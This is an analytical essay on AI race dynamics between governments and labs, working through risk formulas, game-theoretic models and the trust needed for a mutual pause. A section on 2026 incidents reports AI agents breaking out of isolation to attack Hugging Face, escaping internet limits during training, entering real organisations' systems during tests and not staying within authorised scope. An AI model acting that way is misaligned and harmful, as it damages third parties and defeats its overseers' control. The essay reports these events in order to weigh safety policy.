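Some evidence suggests that companies do give up time. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote on X that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company that delays a release can still use the model and develop the next one. It gives up sales but keeps most of its technical lead, and only the technical lead gives it time before the dangerous step.

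The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 comes closer. Anthropic put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by then. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

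In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter writer asks how outsiders would know the pause had happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough. But the writer also found the delay mentioned in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

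Giving up six weeks doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day. Neither the company nor any government has yet shown what it would do if safety required giving up a year.

### What the 2026 incidents say about own risk

In 2026, American laboratories received unwelcome evidence about their own safety. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

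Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The Future of Life Institute rates OpenAI and Anthropic highest for safety.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI's large run restarted, one of the company's agents again got past the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI paused more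 widely and, according to Reuters, shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An official who wants to race can point out that the companies investigated the failures, published them and stopped work even though it set them back, as careful developers should. An official who doesn't can answer that the victim went public four days before OpenAI had traced the attack to itself, and that the first pause did not prevent the next incident. Both are right. The companies seem fairly willing to stop work when something goes wrong, but they don't seem able to keep their systems reliably within bounds.

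As with any warning shot, how far this should change the decision depends on whose risk it changes. Suppose the government raises a, its estimate of the risk if it wins, from 10% to 16%. With even odds of winning, racing now carries a total risk of 20.5%, slightly worse than the 20% from yielding. But the government might decide that these systems are hard for anyone to control, and also add 6 points to the risk if the rival wins, whether or not the government races. Racing then carries 23.5% and yielding 26%, so racing keeps its original advantage of 2.5 points. Badly configured tests are a fault in a particular laboratory and bear on a. The agents' readiness to attack once they could reach real systems probably has more to do with how everyone now trains them, so the incidents justify raising both estimates, though not necessarily equally.

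### When a racer marks its own work

Anthropic has been fairly open about how poorly it can measure the risks of its own models. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, though passing doesn't show that they are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A race makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for testing and brings the next model sooner.

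The Manhattan Project's scientists could at least calculate the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the ocean or the air, a danger that had alarmed Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe was convinced that it could not happen. Others were less sure, and on the way to the first test Enrico Fermi joked that ignition would take a miracle and that the chance of a miracle was about 10%. The calculated chance was slightly below Compton's limit of three in a million, and the project went on.

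Polborn calls the idea that anyone could estimate the risk so exactly "pure fantasy". In any one simulation of the explosion the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers sometimes chose the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had assumed that lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, would be nearly inert. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate for ignition was perhaps 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. Much larger explosions have since left the atmosphere intact, so Bethe was right, but that doesn't make three in a million a sound estimate given what anyone knew in 1945.

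The case differs from AI because a German bomb would have been as likely to ignite the atmosphere as an American one, so the danger gave neither side a safety reason to get there first. The Americans ran the risk because they wanted to win, or could not bear to lose. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not rule out a runaway reaction and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect. If Speer is right, fear of igniting the atmosphere helped discourage Germany from pursuing the bomb.

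Compton at least named his limit before he had the answer. Anthropic also named limits in advance, but rewrote the policy as its models were approaching some of them. It says it did this before reaching the higher levels to be open about what it could not do alone. A government that means to race for safety's sake could follow Compton's example by writing down the value of a at which it would stop, and have people outside the race estimate the actual value.

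A state should also allow for its risk estimate being wrong. Suppose a laboratory's engineers argue that its risk is 10%, but outside reviewers think there is a one-in-five chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 40%. The overall risk is then 16%, which is too high for racing to be the safer choice at even odds.

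## Judging how racing changes the rival's behaviour

A state can be right that it is the safer side and still make catastrophe more likely by racing, if the race makes its rival much more careless. The rise in the rival's risk, b′ − b, is the pressure effect. Rearranging the condition for racing to lower the total risk gives the largest pressure effect that the argument can bear:

b′ − b < (b − a)·p/(1−p).

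Suppose the state would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it won, and its rival would run a 20% risk if the state didn't race. If the state has an even chance of winning, racing lowers the overall risk only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the rival's risk. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the limit is 5 points. With an 80% chance, it is 40 points, so the rival's risk could almost triple without raising the overall risk.

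Nobody has measured this effect in an AI programme. The nearest thing to direct evidence is companies' written statements. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, so it evidently expects competition to change its own safety decisions. That suggests the effect is real even in a company that outsiders rate as careful, but does not show how large it is. To guess at its size, a government has to ask what makes developers neglect safety, a question that several models of technology races address.

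### Safety as a choice

The formula treats a, b and b′ as fixed numbers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how safe to be. A team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

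A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. On the scale used so far, enmity equals W/(1 + C), so it falls as catastrophe becomes more severe. If both sides come to think catastrophe is worse, and nothing else changes, each cuts fewer corners.

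The effect of a close race is easiest to see when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth the danger as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without giving the laggard reason to overtake.

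With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If the laggard drops back until the gap is 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If the rival is the leader, a state that keeps the gap at 0.2 rather than 0.4 adds 40 percentage points to the risk. With e at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for the leader to take every precaution.

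The pressure effect should therefore be largest when the race is close and losing it seems almost as bad as ruin. A state has some influence over how bad losing seems to its rival, because the rival's enmity depends partly on what it expects the winner to do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to this model. If the winner has promised half of its prize to causes that every firm values as highly as its own victory, enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the risk drops from 60% to 20%. States would find such a promise harder to believe than firms might. But a government that announces it will dominate the world once it wins raises its rival's enmity, so it should also raise its own estimate of b′.

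Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out rivals who are careless by nature. In the model, a team with no competitors gains nothing by skimping on safety and chooses complete safety, so the risk without competition (b) is always zero and all the risk comes from competitive pressure. Anyone who believes that a rival's engineers are incompetent, or that its officials do not believe in the danger, has to add that risk separately. The model helps identify what changes the rival's risk, but a government that took its percentages literally would overestimate the size of the change.

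### What the racers know about each other

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) and weight of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
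|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, their own included. Each then thinks it has an even chance of winning, and if it wins after cutting corners on safety, it runs the extra risk itself. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by cutting corners, which is dangerous when all the teams are weak because one that cut corners then wins. When capabilities are public, a weak team that is far behind gives up, but two teams that are almost level both cut corners. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, but private knowledge can be worse when enmity is low and corner-cutting decides the race, as in the last row.

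The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the gap. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its two-state model, the leader's odds of winning are e^(m × gap) to 1 (e ≈ 2.72), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and m measures how strongly that gap determines the winner. At m = 0 each state has a 50% chance. At m = 6 a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the older one.

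When luck affects the race, states that know nothing about capabilities are still the safest, and they are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. But public knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with fairly high enmity (0.9) and μ at 1.44, where the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, states that can see each other's progress run less risk than states that know only their own. Luck weakens the temptation to cheat in a close race, because a small lead no longer decides the outcome, but it does much less to reassure a state that does not know where it stands.

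More decisive races are also generally more dangerous in themselves. If neither state can see the other's capability, risk always rises with decisiveness (m), unless the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by a coin toss, and in their simulations of this case it dips slightly once m passes 20.

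They think races become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their findings on fission. By 1942, when the estimates had narrowed, secrecy and spending had increased sharply. If AI follows the same pattern, the pressure effect will be small while nobody knows what will work and will grow near the end, when the rival's safety matters most. A government that judges b′ from the rival's conduct today would then underestimate it. The atomic bomb is only one case, though, and the war alone would explain much of the secrecy.

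Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's, as it would if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because part of the benefit goes to the other. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety counts equally, each state chooses a little over half the safety it would choose if only the winner's counted.

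In the model, states also differ in how much they mind a disaster. It assumes that democracies mind more, by analogy with the greater care they take to limit casualties in war. In all three information conditions, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy that cuts corners than against another democracy. Each state therefore puts pressure on the other, and a careful state that races a careless one should expect its own risk, a, to rise as well.

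### A rival that falls behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a wide gap between racers can be more dangerous than a close race. In the older model, a close race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. In the paper's game, two states slowly learn about a technology over many rounds and may deploy it at any time. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state better odds of finishing first, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. The danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge, so states have a reason to wait.

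Suppose two states are level and each can deploy a cautious version of the technology. Each try has a 10% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of disaster. If both wait until somebody masters the technology, each wins half the time and so loses half of e on average. Deploying now is worthwhile only if 10% of that loss is more than the 1% danger, which requires e to be above 0.2. If losing is worth nothing (W = 1), this means C must be below 4. If both states think catastrophe is at least four times as bad as winning is good, neither gains by deploying while the other waits.

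When enmity is higher, the effect of a lagging state catching up depends on its chance of winning with the technology it already has. If that chance is poor, the state will wait, and catching up raises the risk. If the chance is decent and the state hates losing, it will gamble on its cruder technology. Catching up would then lower the risk, because the state could get the same performance from a version it understood better. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases in which the cautious version is nearly safe, the powerful version is moderately risky and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast, and their simulations suggest that it holds more widely. They also assume that the two sides settle on the safest stable outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) appears from its title to reach a similar conclusion.

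This is a problem for the plan of building a lead and then using it to work on safety. An American lead of about seven months would leave China behind but still capable, which is roughly the position in which a hostile laggard gambles. A lead large enough to make China give up might lower b′, and so might a smaller one that left the two almost level. Nobody can tell whether a given lead would prompt the laggard to gamble without knowing how good its cruder systems are.

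Making AI safer can also make a race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues consider a case with fairly low enmity (0.3), in which one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it throughout the race. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use the cautious version. Research that reduced the danger of the powerful version from 25% to 18% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because states would start using a version they had avoided. At high enmity, states use the powerful version anyway, so making it safer usually helps. A state that shares safety research with a careless rival, hoping to lower b, should check that the improvement is big enough to outweigh the risks the rival may take in response.

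In some cases the leader deploys early, taking a risk it would rather avoid, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this model, such racing out of fear comes from both sides' incentives, not from any misjudgment. It disappears if a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, though the ordinary wish to win remains.

### Whether the rival would race anyway

All these models assume that both sides are already racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one state's racing helps draw its rival into the race. A state that races may convince its opponent that only racing will prevent defeat and that there is no prospect of mutual restraint. A state can also discourage its opponent from racing without racing itself, for example through threats or agreements. They wrote in 2025, when in their view no AI race between states had begun.

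They set out the choice as a table of payoffs, which starts as a prisoner's dilemma and changes as their argument proceeds. In the final version, a state gets 5 if neither races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the opponent races. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the numbers can be used to illustrate how much influence over the opponent is worth. If the state's choice doesn't affect the opponent's, holding back is better only if the opponent is more than one-third likely to hold back too. If racing is certain to make the opponent race, holding back is better if the opponent is more than one-fifth likely to respond by holding back too.

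The usual defence of racing is that the rival would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state cannot realistically be certain of this. They add that even if it were, racing could still be wrong because ruin may be so much worse than defeat, though they do not say what the state should do in that case.

The reply confuses two claims that support different figures. One is that the rival will build advanced AI whatever happens. Even then, it may move more hastily when somebody is chasing it, so b′ can be well above b. The other, stronger claim is that the rival's pace would be the same with or without a foreign competitor, which would considerably strengthen the case for racing. Suppose that, in the first worked example, the rival is hurrying for reasons of its own and will run a 25% risk either way. Yielding then carries a 25% risk instead of 20%, against 17.5% for racing,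 and the severity at which the state should race drops from 4.5 to about 1.2.

Evidence for the stronger claim would come from inside the rival country. Chinese developers compete with one another as well as with American ones, and a company already cutting corners to beat a domestic competitor may have little room to cut more to beat a foreign one. The same is true of American companies. But a race between governments could bring in state money, secrecy and military deadlines that domestic competition would not. The size of the pressure effect probably depends mostly on whether a government steps in, and a foreign race is one of the more likely reasons it would.

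States have been wrong about a rival's pace before. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter to Roosevelt warned of a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, write that the American project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

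In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the Americans would think they were too far behind and give up. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how a state that believes it is weak takes risks when its rival's strength is hidden. The case also shows that a rival's boasts are a poor guide to what it would have done if left alone.

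### When both sides reason alike

Two states can each apply the argument for racing to the other. If both hold the beliefs from the first worked example, each puts its own risk of causing catastrophe at 10% and the other's at 20%, or 25% when raced. If each also fears catastrophe enough to think racing worthwhile, both race, each expecting a total risk of 17.5% instead of 20%.

Now suppose that the two states are equally safe, and that each would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if unhurried and 25% in a race. If they race, the risk is 25% whoever wins. If either yields, the other can proceed unhurried and the risk is 20%. Both governments raced to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, but together they raised it by 5.

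Here, greater fear of catastrophe makes the world more dangerous, even though both governments are right to worry about it. At C = 2, neither government thinks racing is worthwhile. At C = 10, each believes that racing leaves it 0.1375 better off than yielding, when it is actually 0.6875 worse off.

One of the two states may be right. If the first would run a 10% risk in a race and the second is the careless one, the race carries a 17.5% risk, and the first state was right to prefer that to the 20% risk from yielding. But the second state, which believes the same things with the names reversed, could have reduced the risk to 10% or less by yielding. The argument leads both states to race, even though the one with worse judgement about safety ought to yield.

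If a government allows for some chance that it is no safer than its rival and would run the same 25% risk in a race, its overall risk is a weighted average of 10% and 25%. Racing makes the world safer only if that average is below 15%, so the government has to be more than two-thirds sure that it is the safer side. If its rival also thinks it is safer, at most one of them is right, and a government with no information that its rival lacks has no reason to put its own chance of being the safer side above one half.

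To raise its estimate that it is the more careful side from a half to two-thirds, a state needs evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the answer, such as results from tests that the same outsiders ran on both countries' systems. Its own laboratories' belief that they are more careful is not enough, since the rival's laboratories presumably believe the same about themselves.

### When fear provokes and when it deters

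Scholars of international relations studied this kind of trap, which they call the security dilemma, long before anyone applied it to AI. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted to attack. Robert Jervis, the best-known writer on the dilemma, thought it was most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

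A state that wants to win the AI race to prevent an accident buys the same chips, hires the same engineers and keeps the same secrets as one that wants to win in order to rule. The rival therefore has little reason to believe that the state is trying to prevent an accident. If the rival concludes that the state wants to rule, it expects losing to be worse, and its greater enmity leads it to cut more corners. The careful state's good intentions reduce the pressure effect only if the rival can see them.

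In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd defines mistrust as the belief that the other side would rather exploit one's cooperation than return it. Two trustworthy states can end up in conflict, but seeing a conflict should still make an observer think it more likely that at least one of them is untrustworthy. He thinks the Cold War was not mainly a misunderstanding, because the Soviet Union really was expansionist. By the same reasoning, an official who sees a rival racing hard to build AI has reason to think somewhat worse of it. How much worse depends on how often a frightened, well-meaning government would race too, and the arguments for racing out of fear imply that it would do so fairly often. An official who finds those arguments convincing should therefore treat the rival's racing as only weak evidence of bad intentions.

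*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models how a little mistrust can spread. In the model, almost every government would prefer that nobody armed, but a few would arm whatever the others did, and no government knows which kind it is facing. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for every government to arm.

As a simplified example, suppose that one government in ten would race regardless. Another tenth would race if they saw at least a 10% chance of the other side racing, the next tenth at 20%, and so on. The second group sees a 10% chance and races. That raises the chance to 20% and brings in the third group, and so on until every government is racing. If the second group had needed a 15% chance, only the first group would have raced. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking beforehand can nearly always prevent the race if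 few enough governments would race regardless.

Their later work contrasts contests like this one with contests in which expecting aggression makes a state back down, as in Chicken. An AI race can be of either kind, and the severity of catastrophe and the pressure effect largely decide which. Take the first worked example again, with its racing cost of 0.35, and suppose that a world in which neither state builds advanced AI is worth 0. A state that goes ahead alone pays the same cost and runs its own 10% risk. Its best choice is then as follows:

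| Severity of catastrophe (C) | If the rival holds back | If the rival goes ahead and racing adds 5 points to its risk | If the rival goes ahead and racing adds 15 points to its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go ahead | Yield | Yield |
| 5 | Go ahead | Race | Yield |
| 10 | Hold back | Race | Yield |

At C = 2 the state is playing Chicken. It would like to race, but gives way to a determined rival. At C = 10, with a small pressure effect, it is in a stag hunt and does whatever its rival does. Two such states could hold back indefinitely if each trusted the other to do so, but a rumour that one had started racing would make the other race too.

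With the larger pressure effect, a state at C = 10 stays out of the race even when its rival races, so a false rumour would do no harm. The same fear of catastrophe, careless rival and even chance of winning can therefore lead to a spiral or to restraint, depending on whether racing adds 5 or 15 points to a number neither government can observe.

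## Weighing a race against a mutual pause

In the first worked example, racing carries a 17.5% risk of catastrophe and yielding carries 20%. A government may conclude from this that it has to race, but it has only compared racing with stopping while its rival continues. If its rival stopped as well, the risk might fall to 5%, and racing would then be more than three times as dangerous as stopping. So the government also has to consider how likely the rival is to join a pause. Even a rival whose engineers take too few precautions may be willing, since its leaders may be glad of a reason to stop.

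### How much trust a pause needs

A mutual pause leaves some danger. A third country or a secret laboratory might carry on, and when the pause ends somebody may build advanced AI, though with more safety research to draw on. The example uses m for the remaining chance of catastrophe and sets it at 5%, which is illustrative, like the other figures.

Suppose the state stops and invites its rival to do the same. With probability q the rival joins, and the risk is m. Otherwise the rival carries on unhurried, so the state has in effect yielded, and the risk is b. The total is

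q·m + (1−q)·b.

Racing carries the total risk worked out earlier, which is R for short. Pausing is safer than racing when q·m + (1−q)·b is below R, which means

q > (b − R)/(b − m).

This fraction is the trust threshold, which follows from the total-risk formula rather than a published model. The numerator is how much racing reduces risk compared with yielding, and the denominator is how much a mutual pause reduces risk compared with yielding. In the first example these are 2.5 and 15 percentage points, so the threshold is about 17%. The government is right that racing is safer than yielding, but it should still stop if it thinks the rival has a better than one-in-six chance of stopping too.

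When racing raises the rival's risk to 35%, as in the second example, R is 22.5% and the threshold is below zero. Pausing is then safer even if the rival is certain to refuse.

A state facing a more careless rival must be more confident that the rival will join a pause. With b at 40% and b′ at 45%, racing carries a 27.5% risk, and the state needs to be about 36% confident. Fear of the rival's carelessness can therefore lead a state to reject a pause it would otherwise have tried.

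This effect has a limit. A state that races has a chance p of winning and replacing the rival's risk of catastrophe with its own, a. If it loses, racing has raised the rival's risk. A state that pauses has a chance q that the rival joins and the risk becomes m. If the rival doesn't join, its risk is unchanged. If a mutual pause is at least as safe as the state's own victory (m no higher than a), pausing is safer whenever the rival is more likely to join than the state is to win, however careless the rival is. A government that gives itself an even chance of winning and considers only catastrophe then never needs the rival's chance of joining to be above 50% for pausing to be safer.

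How much a pause reduces the risk matters as much as the rival's willingness to join it. If the risk remaining under a pause were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold in the first example would rise from 17% to 25%, and at 15% it would be 50%. A pause that both sides expect to collapse within months may not justify much trust.

### The wish to win

The threshold above is based only on the risk of catastrophe. A state that also cares who wins needs more trust in its rival before it pauses, because if the rival does not pause too, the state loses the race as well as the chance to reduce the danger.

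To see how much more, suppose that a mutual pause ends with one side building advanced AI carefully, that each side is equally likely to be the one, and that racing costs nothing. The other figures are those of the first example. The trust the state needs then depends on the winner's advantage, W, and the severity of catastrophe, C:

| Winner's advantage (W) | C = 2 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
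| 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 27% | 18% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 19% |

A state that doesn't care who wins has a threshold of 17%, however severe the catastrophe. A state that cares a great deal about losing and only moderately about catastrophe has a threshold of about two-thirds. As it comes to see catastrophe as worse, its threshold falls towards 17%. The same rise in severity that gives this state a stronger reason to race than to yield also makes it more willing to try a pause. Fear of the rival's carelessness, by contrast, raises the threshold.

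A penalty for racing also lowers the trust threshold. With the 0.35 penalty from the first example, the state at W = 0.5 and C = 10 needs about 8% trust instead of 27%. A permanent pause raises the threshold, because both sides give up the benefits of advanced AI. If a world without advanced AI is worth 0, the same state needs 44% trust when racing carries no penalty, and at C = 2 no amount of trust is enough.

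### An American example

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give their own example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. A government that puts national survival first will therefore build, accepting a 10% risk to all of humanity.

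The 20% in this example combines the risks of defeat and accident, so it is not b. If half of it were Chinese dominance with the AI under control, holding back would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, the same as building, and fear of defeat would be the only reason to build. The example also implies that a government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will not build.

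Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think a bargain is achievable. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other state. Katzke and Futerman take no position on whether this is true, but they argue that anyone who believes it should also believe the race is too dangerous to enter.

They first point to the risk of war. A nuclear power that is about to lose its deterrent for good has a reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. The leader avoids this only if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, in which case it isn't racing; if the leader can hide the project, which is unlikely to work at that size; or if the rival thinks it might win, in which case it is close behind and the leader has no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for the plan of building a lead and then using it to slow down for safety,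 because a lead large enough for that may also be large enough to provoke an attack.

The next danger is losing control of the AI system. A system could defeat every army and every competing system only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and the faster they grow, the less time there is to develop methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, and a democracy would have little chance to prevent that if the race were run in secret.

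If these dangers are large, both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and each would build it only because it expected the other to. In the paper's table, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it holds back alone. (The numbers fit the paper's text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

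The 11% and 90% figures differ because the calculations include different things. The American example weighs only the 10% risk of losing control against a single fear, Chinese success. The table assumes that winning alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which would be reasonable if war and the loss of democracy were likely results of a race. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to take both seriously but no estimates, so a reader who thinks war unlikely will get a figure nearer 90%.

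### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same kind of game more simply, with loss of control as the only danger. The payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for losing to a rival's safe AI, and 0 if neither side builds. Whichever side wins has the same probability, P, of causing a catastrophe, which has a payoff of −C.

If the rival is building, a state always does better to build too. If the rival is holding back, building is worth

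(1−P) − P·C

on average, and holding back is worth 0. Building therefore pays only if P is below 1/(1+C). Below that point the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would break any agreement. Above it, neither side wants to build if the other won't, so the game is a stag hunt. The essay gives the case of a state that thinks catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, for which the turning point is 10%. The formula is the same as the one for standing firm in Chicken, but here it sets the point at which a state would rather keep a bargain than cheat.

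The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence can't work for advanced AI. He said a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. He concluded that a bargain would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe were well above 50%. Under the essay's formula, the threshold is 50% or higher only for a state that considers catastrophe at most as bad as winning is good.

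Ash's worry about being caught out still matters because it affects how much trust the bargain needs. The essay's assumptions imply that a state should hold back only if q, the chance that its rival also holds back, is above (1−P)/(P·C). With C at 9, that threshold is about 81% when P is 12%, just past the turning point. It falls to 44% when P is 20% and to 26% when P is 30%. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% threshold would rise to 62%. The essay is right that the severity of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make a mutual pause very hard to reach.

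One reader objected that the value of winning might exceed the harm of a catastrophe, since the winner could direct the resources of the future. The reader also thought that a leader who hoped advanced AI would end ageing might take large risks to get it soon. The essay's author doubted that heads of government think this way, though company heads might. A leader who does think this way has a low C and will break a pause unless the risk is very high.

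The essay assumes both sides run the same risk, but the bargain is less stable when their risks differ. A state's temptation to cheat depends on its estimate of its own risk. At C = 10, a state that would run a 10% risk loses 0.1 on average by building while its rival holds back, so it keeps the bargain. A state that would run a 5% risk gains 0.45, so it cheats. The side that believes it is careful therefore has more reason to break a pause. If both sides believe this of themselves, as the argument for racing out of fear leads them to, both are tempted.

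### Who stops first

Two firms or states that would both like to stop still have to reach the point where both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this with two firms that improve a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. The risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped. They think this model, too, may apply to states.

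If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they never go beyond a certain level of technology. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, that reassurance weakens, because the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster.

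Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about the rival, which may be of a type that never stops whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. In one of their numerical examples, if time is measured in years, a race ends in disaster after a year on average and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Their formulas then give three zones:

| Trust in the rival | What happens |
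|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once or race until disaster, and neither will stop first |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, so two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever |

At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because any race in the model that goes on long enough ends in disaster, so a firm has much to gain from even a small chance of stopping it.

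Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make a mutual pause harder to reach. A firm that is supposed to stop on an agreed date can instead carry on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When proof comes quickly, the firm loses little by waiting, so both firms wait and neither stops. But faster news also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. In the same example, with trust at about 8%, the firms can stop together if news takes longer than about 28 months on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

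Real governments do not know where they fall on such a chart, but the result suggests that half-measures could backfire. An inspection scheme that shows each side a rival's halt a year after it happens might remove the reason to stop on an agreed date without giving either side enough reason to stop first.

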